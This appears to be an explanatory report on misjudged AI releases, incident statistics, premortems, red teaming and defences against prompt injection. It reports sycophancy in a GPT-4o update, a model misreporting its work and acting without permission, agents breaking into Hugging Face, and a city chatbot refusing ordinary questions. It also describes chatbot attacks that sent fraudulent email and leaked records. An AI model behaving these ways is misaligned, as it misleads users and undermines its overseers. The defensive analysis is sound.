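### The planning fallacy and forecasts by experts

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. People forecast by imagining the steps of the plan, and they usually imagine them going well. It is more accurate to base the forecast on how long comparable projects took, without considering the details of the current one. A developer forecasts from the plan when they look at a working refund assistant and count the tasks left before release.

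Some of the best evidence on professionals' forecasts about AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use the tools. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the tools' average effect on completion time.

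| | Effect of AI tools on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Their estimates afterwards are perhaps more worrying for a team with a prototype, because the developers had by then used the tools on real work and still believed they had saved time. A team that has worked with its assistant for two months may be just as sure of how often it fails, and just as wrong if nobody has counted the failures.

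In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people accurately predicted how long they would take when working alone, but with AI they took almost a minute longer than they expected. The planning fallacy alone doesn't explain this difference, because it would make people too optimistic in both cases. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), simple tasks took 86 seconds with AI, twice the 43 seconds people had predicted. People may have imagined asking and getting a good answer, and left out the time to write the request and check the reply. In METR's trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

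People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance programmers wrote a small, self-contained program. They finished 56% faster with the tool but estimated a gain of only about 35%. A short task with clear requirements is much like a demonstration, while real use is more like work on a large, old software project. People who judge the tool correctly on the short task will still be too optimistic if they expect the same help on the large project.

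The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The original forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in early 2025 but may therefore have been about right a year later.

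The later forecasts also seem to give some indication of where AI helps. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

In early 2026, 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) still reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Seven of them reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains may have made them more careful, although METR notes that they may have overcorrected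 or may do different work.

### Do professional teams make the same mistakes?

A team has advantages over the people in most of these experiments. Its developers know what is in the instructions, can read records of failed conversations and can judge the model by more than one answer. Vafa and colleagues' participants saw only one answer, from an unnamed model.

Expertise in AI does not clearly protect people from misjudging what a system can do. In METR's trial, the machine-learning experts made a worse forecast than the developers, and He and colleagues found no benefit from experience as a user. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. None of these people had built the system they were judging. Builders know more about their system's faults, but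 they have also watched it improve for months and would like it to work.

Newer models won't stop people from reasoning about AI as if it were a person, but how much harm this habit does depends on the model. If a current model gets almost every easy request right, a developer who assumes it will do so will seldom be wrong. The banking tests showed that current models are still uneven, so the assumption can still mislead developers. How often it does is unknown, because these studies would have to be rerun on current models.

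People also misjudge AI in both directions. They overrate it on easy problems, on unfamiliar topics where it is weak, and in decisions where they expect it to share their judgement. They underrate it on hard problems and after it makes a strange mistake. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people misjudge where an AI system will fail than that they always expect too few failures.

Even if teams overestimate and underestimate their systems equally often, many releases could still disappoint, because teams release the systems they believe are good enough. Suppose ten teams have assistants that each fail 2% of the time. Five teams believe the rate is 1% and five believe it is 3%, so their average estimate is correct. If teams release only assistants they believe fail less than 2% of the time, five assistants reach the public, and each fails twice as often as its team expected.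 The five pessimistic teams hold theirs back, so nobody hears about those assistants.

To measure how far real teams misjudge their systems, researchers would have to collect forecasts before release and compare them with what happened. Each team member would privately write down the expected failure rate for each type of request, the failure modes they thought likely, and the chance of a serious incident in the first month. The researchers would need to define "serious" in advance and count both the failure modes nobody listed and those that were more common than expected. They would also have to include teams that decided against release.

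Such a study would not have to be very large. Suppose 40 teams each estimated a 5% chance of a serious incident in the first month. If their estimates were accurate, we would expect about two incidents. If the incidents were also unrelated, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing eight or more.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared developers' forecasts of the failures customers meet with measured results. METR's trials come closest, but they test professionals' forecasts of how much time programmers save. Researchers would also have to separate private forecasts from official ones. A developer who privately expects an incident but signs a document calling the risk low has judged the system correctly, and the company has released it for some other reason, such as commercial pressure.

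## Why do organisations release systems despite warning signs?

A bad release can happen for three reasons: nobody foresaw the failure, someone foresaw it but wrongly judged it too unlikely or too minor to delay the release, or the organisation expected it and went ahead anyway. Broader testing can reveal unforeseen failures, and better measurement can correct a bad estimate, but neither will change a decision to accept a known risk.

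### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence dates from before the failure, when nobody yet had a reason to look wise or innocent.

| Explanation | Records from before the release | Usual response to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | No test, warning or discussion of it | Surprise, then a fix or withdrawal |
| Misjudged | A low estimate, or a warning that someone overruled | A revised estimate, then a fix or withdrawal |
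| Accepted | A realistic estimate, or a defence prepared in advance | The system stays in use, perhaps with a disclaimer |

The response is weaker evidence than the records, because a company that had accepted a system's faults may still withdraw it once newspapers report them. It also matters whose knowledge the records show. If a tester at the refund shop knew that the assistant mishandled gift cards but the manager who approved the release did not, only the tester foresaw the failure.

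Accepting a risk can be sensible. If 50 wrong refunds a month cost the shop $2,000 and the assistant saves $20,000, the shop should probably release the assistant, as long as customers don't bear the loss.

Anyone who reads the records afterwards also has to allow for hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge how likely various outcomes of little-known events had been, including a nineteenth-century war. Those he told what had happened rated that outcome as more likely than people he hadn't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) showed how much hindsight can affect blame. Three-quarters of one group, asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Most of another group, who learned that the flood had happened, found the city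 negligent for not taking the same precaution.

Hindsight also makes single warnings look more important than they were. After a leak, an investigator may find a message in which a developer worried about leaks. But the developers may have written 200 messages about different dangers. The investigator has to count the ones that came to nothing to judge whether this one deserved more attention. A failure doesn't prove that the team's estimate of the risk was wrong, either, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

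### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. On 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

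The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the developers tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the results of automated tests and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had no pre-release test for it and had not asked the expert testers to look for it. The company released the update because the trial users liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the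 testers.

OpenAI seems to have released this update mostly because it misjudged the risk. It had foreseen sycophancy in general, and its written principles discouraged such behaviour, but it underestimated the problem in this case and withdrew the update within days. An earlier decision about testing made the misjudgement easier. OpenAI had focused its launch-blocking safety tests mainly on harm by malicious users, and it used tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

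The favourable user trial should have counted for little on this question, because people tend to like flattery. Evidence can help to decide between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and that users like 90% of the good updates and 90% of the bad ones. A successful trial then leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their unease raises the chance to

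(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

A 25% chance might not justify cancelling an update, but it would probably justify a few more days of testing when hundreds of millions of people will use the result.

This reading is less certain because OpenAI wrote the account itself, and an honest mistake is a more flattering explanation than an accepted risk. The account also does not include how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they reported unease about every update, it would have been no more informative than the user trial.

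### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's decision to launch a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice probably has a different explanation from its decision to keep the chatbot running.

New York City launched its AI chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using information from more than 2,000 official web pages. An early version of the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", so officials had considered wrong answers at least in general terms. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). A contractor on the panel recalled that Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" and wanted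 to work through concerns without letting them slow the project down.

These remarks date from after the launch, so they are imperfect evidence of what officials believed before it. But they suggest that Kim knew about the failure mode and thought the city had avoided it, in which case the launch was a misjudged risk.

On 29 March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams said the chatbot would stay online while his staff fixed it. The city added a more prominent warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

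The city therefore accepted the risk of keeping the chatbot online. Adams argued that the system needed real-world use to improve, and his chief adviser compared it to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. Real use does help, but the city could have invited a few hundred business owners to test the chatbot, warned them about its faults, and taken it off the public website in the meantime. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

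The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. In March 2025 the city also extended the chatbot to general government services. By December, the main complaints were that it answered inconsistently and refused ordinary questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes how auditors asked about business trash disposal twice in the same words. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply.

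The auditors and the city's technology office disagreed about how often the system failed. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office divided the negative ratings by all the questions and got about 2%. Neither number is a failure rate, because the office's method treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' percentage covers only the roughly 3% of answers that were rated, by users who may have been unusually annoyed.

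The office also claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors found that it had left some questions out of the calculation, and that accuracy for August was between 84.8% and 92.7% when those questions were included. They recommended red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The office replied that it already did this, but the record it supplied of its 2023 testing was a one-page summary.

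The city eventually closed the chatbot because of a budget gap. A member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice, the city had taken it down and left a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended". Despite closing the chatbot, the new administration had begun to adopt AI itself by July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

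### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

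Like GPT-4o 17 months earlier, the model was better in ways users would notice but had a behaviour problem they might not. This time, tests revealed the problem and OpenAI treated the results as a reason to stop. After the GPT-4o update, it had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 OpenAI also required new models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as people intend, before its staff could use them.

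The dangers became hard to ignore in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds.

OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling because its customers already had a new model. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the company had released GPT-6 Astra that same month. By November, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for outside testing. The case shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a launch because of a warning, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without a recent product to sell. Zeff calls such cancellations rare, but some companies probably drop models before anyone outside has heard of them, so the true number is likely higher than the reported one.

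### Why release is often the easier choice

Teams get more credit for launching a product than for preventing a failure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers who try to get companies to act on ethical problems. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics their companies rewarded. The GPT-4o testers had the same difficulty, because they felt that something was off but had no number to set against a successful user trial. *It's about Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that software engineers who saw an ethical problem often lacked the power to get it fixed.

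These researchers mostly asked people who had already noticed a problem. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), however, interviewed 35 practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* and found that teams often didn't learn that their product treated some groups unfairly until customers complained or the press reported it. Teams also had trouble predicting which groups to check. Bad incentives can't fully explain failures that nobody had noticed, though they can explain why teams had no time to look for them.

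Late security and legal reviews also make problems harder to fix before launch. If a security engineer first sees the refund assistant a week before its launch, fixing any serious problem means missing the date. If the engineer had reviewed it while the developers were building the lookup tool, adding a check on who owns an order would have taken an afternoon. A lawyer brought in during the last week can add a disclaimer, but it is too late to redesign the product.

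Interview studies only partly support blaming late review. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Earlier review would not have helped much if the security team didn't know what to look for. The study predates the current generation of agents, and security teams have learned a lot since.

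Sometimes an organisation understands the risk but releases the system anyway because other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose the assistant saves the shop $20,000 a month, with a 1% chance each month of a leak that does $3 million of damage. If the shop would pay a tenth of that and its customers would bear the rest, the expected monthly losses are $3,000 for the shop and $27,000 for the customers. The shop can therefore expect to gain $17,000 a month by releasing the assistant, although it and its customers together lose $10,000 a month on average. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk would not change the shop's decision, but a law that made it pay for all the damage would.

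Air Canada had to pay because Jake Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal. A New York waiter whose employer kept the tips on a chatbot's advice would probably never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also gradually accept a risk that it would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in its booster rockets failed. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the seals, but engineers had found such damage on earlier flights. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, they came to treat the damage as acceptable.

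Vaughan argued that the managers were following procedures under which the damage had gradually come to count as normal, and that they did not knowingly risk lives. Normalisation thus leads people to misjudge the risk behind a warning, although outsiders who read the records later may think that the organisation knew and didn't care.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the rule of three shows how little the 24 earlier safe returns had proved. Even if all 24 flights had taken place under the same conditions, their record would have been compatible with a disaster risk of almost 12% per flight. The last launch was also colder than the earlier ones, which made the seals stiffer, so the record was a poorer guide than that calculation implies.

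Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies the idea to language models. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly rely on model output they know is unreliable, especially in agents, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. In a post about the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes enough economic harm to make headlines.

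The argument is stronger for attacks than for accidents. If the refund assistant handles 300,000 ordinary conversations in six months and pays the wrong amount in 30 of them, the shop can estimate its error rate. But if nobody sends it a hidden instruction in that time, the shop still doesn't know whether one would work. The first person who tries may succeed, and may then tell others, as happened with Meta's support tool.

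Rehberger argues by analogy, and the interview studies above don't test the argument. To test it, researchers would have to follow teams over time and see whether they gave their agents more power after each month without incidents, even with no new evidence that the agents were safe. The MyCity case is suggestive. The city called its chatbot a beta product, which normally means a test version that will be improved, but two years after the launch the auditors learned that the city had no plans to move it out of beta.

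### Where "95% of AI pilots fail" comes from

People often support claims about bad releases with statistics about failed projects. The best known comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They then estimated how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

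| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, 5 out of 20 succeeded, compared with 40 out of 50 for general-purpose chatbots.

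"Success" meant that users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that worked safely but saved too little money to notice would count as a failure. The researchers called the figures only "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

In August 2025, Fortune reported the result under a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Later retellings often shortened this to "95% of AI projects fail". The original report's summary helped cause the confusion because it switched from organisations with no return to the 5% of pilots that earned millions.

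The older claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail has a similar history. People often credit it to the research organisation RAND, but a 2024 RAND report by Ryseff and colleagues quoted it as an estimate made by others. For the report, RAND conducted 65 interviews with data scientists and engineers, who most often blamed project failures on leaders who had misunderstood or poorly explained the problem AI was supposed to solve.

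None of these numbers measures harm to the public. A company that abandons a prototype because it is too expensive, or because tests revealed a danger, has hurt nobody. GPT-6.1 Astra was a failed project by the usual definition because it never reached customers, while the MyCity chatbot counted for more than two years as a project that had reached production.

### What incident counts leave out

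Databases of AI incidents do record harm, but they can't show how often systems fail. Volunteers and researchers compile them largely from news reports, so the number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that get recorded

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The total doesn't show how much of the rise came from more use of AI, more failures per use or a larger share of failures being recorded. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 and the share of failures recorded stayed the same, the failure rate per use would have fallen by about 22%. If journalists also became more interested in AI and a larger share of failures was recorded as a result, the rate would have fallen further.

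The share of failures that gets recorded also varies between failure modes, because silent failures seldom reach the press. Entries differ in size, so the takeover of thousands of Instagram accounts can count as one incident, as can a single wrong answer about an airline fare. If a database lists ten incidents for one company and two for another, the first may only have more customers or attract more press.

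For a developer, the more useful part of an entry is the description of what went wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows the shop that its own assistant might invent a refund policy, even if the shop doesn't know how often chatbots do this.

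## Which practices find failures before the public does?

The easiest way to find a failure is to imagine it, which takes an afternoon and no software. Watching strangers use the system, paying people to attack it and checking live conversations take more work, but they turn up failures that nobody on the team would have thought of.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, the leader presents the project plan, then tells the team to imagine that it has already failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, including any they would normally leave out to be polite, and reads them out in turn. The project manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. The whole exercise takes an hour or two. At the refund shop, a clerk might write that customers claimed refunds for parcels that had arrived, and a developer might finally mention that the lookup tool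 never checks who owns an order.

The usual evidence for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, writes that this improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. But the researchers counted the reasons and did not judge their quality, as Collins points out in *The premortem*.

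A similar experiment in *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) did measure quality. In it, 64 people with long business experience wrote plans for invented companies. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back from an imagined future and 13.5 when looking forward, but two expert judges rated the average statement no higher. The invented companies had succeeded, so this is only indirect evidence about explaining failures.

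Tests of the full premortem method are more encouraging. Collins describes a 2016 study in which teams of experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that an expert panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the real project's planners had missed. In the thesis *Improving Planning*, army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem, and planning took no longer. However, in one of two later comparisons, asking people for the worst case produced about as many reasons as a premortem did.

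A premortem can produce a long list of reasons for failure without anyone acting on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons each. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams scaled back their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on studies with 2,345 people who made sports predictions, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made them less overconfident, but they blamed more of the imagined failure on outside factors such as bad luck, and they took no more action to improve their results. A developer might similarly write "the model provider changed something" before "we only tested in English". The shop would get more from its list if it turned each reason into a test or a check and assigned someone to do it.

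### Tools that suggest harms

A premortem relies on participants to think of possible failures, and many builders have little practice at this. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who built AI prototypes. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms while writing prompts.

The researchers therefore built Farsight, a tool that works inside the program where a developer writes a prompt. It searches a database of AI incidents for news articles that resemble the prompt and uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions or add more.

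Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people. Each person listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, then considered a different application using Farsight, a simplified version of it, or a written guide that combined existing checklists. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help. On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms the second time, and those who had used the simplified version named 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide named slightly fewer.

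Seven raters, who did not know which aid each person had used, judged how likely and severe the harms were. None of the aids significantly changed the average ratings. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With such noisy ratings, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

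Most people had started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but after using Farsight more of them started with the people who would use the application. They also thought more about deliberate misuse, which developers tend to neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers had listed in their models' documentation with 869 real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias, and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records. People who publish a model have more excuse for missing such risks than a shop whose own application gives away money, because they can't know everything others will use the model for.

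Farsight's users rated its incident articles lower than its other features, partly because many articles had little to do with their prompts. Researchers have since tried to improve the match. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents using explicit features of the planned product, such as how it operates and who uses it. *RealHarm* (2025) collects 136 documented failures of conversational systems, selected from more than 700 incidents. Someone at the shop could read all 136 in a day or two and write a test for each failure that might happen there.

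*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests that these tools may work best for developers who already want to think about harms, so the teams that need them most may benefit least. None of these studies checked whether the harms people imagined later happened. One Farsight participant said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it".

### Testing with people from outside the team

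Testing with strangers finds failures that are common among users but that colleagues don't see, such as people leaving out symptoms in the Oxford trial. With 20 testers, the shop has an 88% chance of seeing a problem that affects one customer in ten, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. If it pays each tester $30 for an hour, the testing costs $600, and somebody has to watch. The shop should choose people who resemble its customers and let them bring their own complaints, since testers following a script would not decide for themselves what to type.

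Simulated customers are far cheaper than real ones, but they reveal different failures. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The same agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a team that relied on them could miss that its product works badly for those customers.

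Real testers can also judge the quality of the help. Zhou and colleagues asked their human customers to rate the agent after each conversation and had language models rate it too. The models consistently gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded people's by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. People's ratings were also only weakly related to the automatic check of whether the database ended in the right state. That check is still useful because it can catch a polite assistant paying the wrong amount, but it can't detect that customers had to explain themselves four times.

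The shop could test with people to discover problems, then write those problems into simulated conversations and rerun the conversations after every change to the instructions or the model.

### Red teaming

Testers from outside the team mostly want the assistant to work, but a red team tries to make it fail, as an attacker would. Published cases suggest that even a small red-teaming effort can find serious faults.

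Companies paid Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, more than $50,000 for reporting flaws he found in customer-service chatbots over a few weekends of testing (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). One flaw was in a feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message so that it seemed to come from a real customer, then typed an instruction into the chat. The chatbot wrote a fraudulent email and sent it from the company's real support address to a person he chose. According to Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents*, most chatbots can send such transcripts, whether or not they use AI. The refund assistant can also send email, but in their 200 test conversations the developers never tried to make it email a stranger.

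Rodney Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month-long exercise against two assistants already in use in the workplace chat program Slack. The assistants acted through accounts with more permissions than the employees instructing them, so an employee could get an assistant to do something the employee was not allowed to do. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

The security company Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a test version of a customer database. Zenity then attacked the copy and extracted complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Zenity sells protection for such agents and tested only a replica, so the result shows that the design could fail, but not that McKinsey's own agent would have.

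In all three cases, the system around the model let it do things it should not have been able to do, or did not check who was asking. A red team can find such faults quickly by listing every action the assistant can take and trying each one as someone who should not be allowed to take it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the exercise should also examine how the organisation works, including its incentives and development process. For the shop, that might mean asking who would notice a series of false refunds on a Saturday night, and whether that person could switch the assistant off.

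A test that finds no flaws is much less informative than one that finds a flaw. Suppose the assistant has a flaw that any skilled attacker has a 5% chance of finding in a week. If four testers work separately for a week, there is an 81% chance that all of them miss it. If 100 such attackers then try for a week after release, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because attackers choose their methods. Stronger attackers can also break much more, as the 2026 attack success rates showed.

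### Limiting what a failure can do

No test can show that an assistant is unbreakable, so the shop also has to limit the damage when it breaks. Part of this is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access it needs. It can see only the signed-in customer's orders and send email only to the address on that customer's account. Ordinary code outside the model should enforce both limits. That code has few branches, so a programmer can test it with conventional methods.

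Limits in code can cap losses even when the model makes the wrong decision. If each refund is about $40 and the payment software allows one refund per order and two automatic refunds per account each year, an attacker who persuades the model can get about $80 a year from each account, and has to place real orders first. Honest customers who need a third refund in the same year will have to wait for a clerk.

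The shop can require a person to approve actions it can't undo. Heaton recommends a second check, ideally by a human, whenever a chatbot moves money, data or access. If 20,000 conversations a month end in a refund and a clerk takes one minute to review each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month and cancel much of the saving. Reviewing only refunds above $100 would take about 17 hours if they make up 5% of the total.

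Approval also becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A clerk who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row will probably not read the next one closely.

### Design patterns against prompt injection

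Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for ways to build a secure agent from a model that remains vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply it, each of which makes the agent less flexible:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Respond to what an action turned up, or do anything not on the list |
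| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change its plan because of something it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Use any detail that does not fit the restricted answer |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Let the model with tools decide based on what the text means |
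| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, and software runs it on the untrusted text | Handle a case that the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Refer back to details in the message |

The dual model is the least obvious of these. Suppose a customer forwards an email from the courier and asks the assistant to send a complaint to the depot it mentions. The model without tools finds the depot's address in the email and stores it under a label such as "address 1". The model with tools then issues the command "send the complaint to address 1" without receiving the address or the rest of the email. Ordinary software replaces the label with the real address when it sends the message. A hidden instruction in the email therefore never reaches the model with tools, although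 the email could still supply a false address.

Planning in advance has a similar gap, because a hidden instruction can still change what an email says even if it cannot add a step to the plan. It also does not protect against a malicious user, because the plan comes from that user's request.

For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. With an action selector, the refund assistant could read a complaint in any language and either open the right form for the right order or pass the customer to a clerk. The customer could not get a refund by manipulating the assistant, because the form and ordinary code would determine the outcome. But the shop would have something close to the form it wanted to replace, only easier to find, and clerks would still have to judge cases like the dented kettle.

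### How companies confine the agents they use

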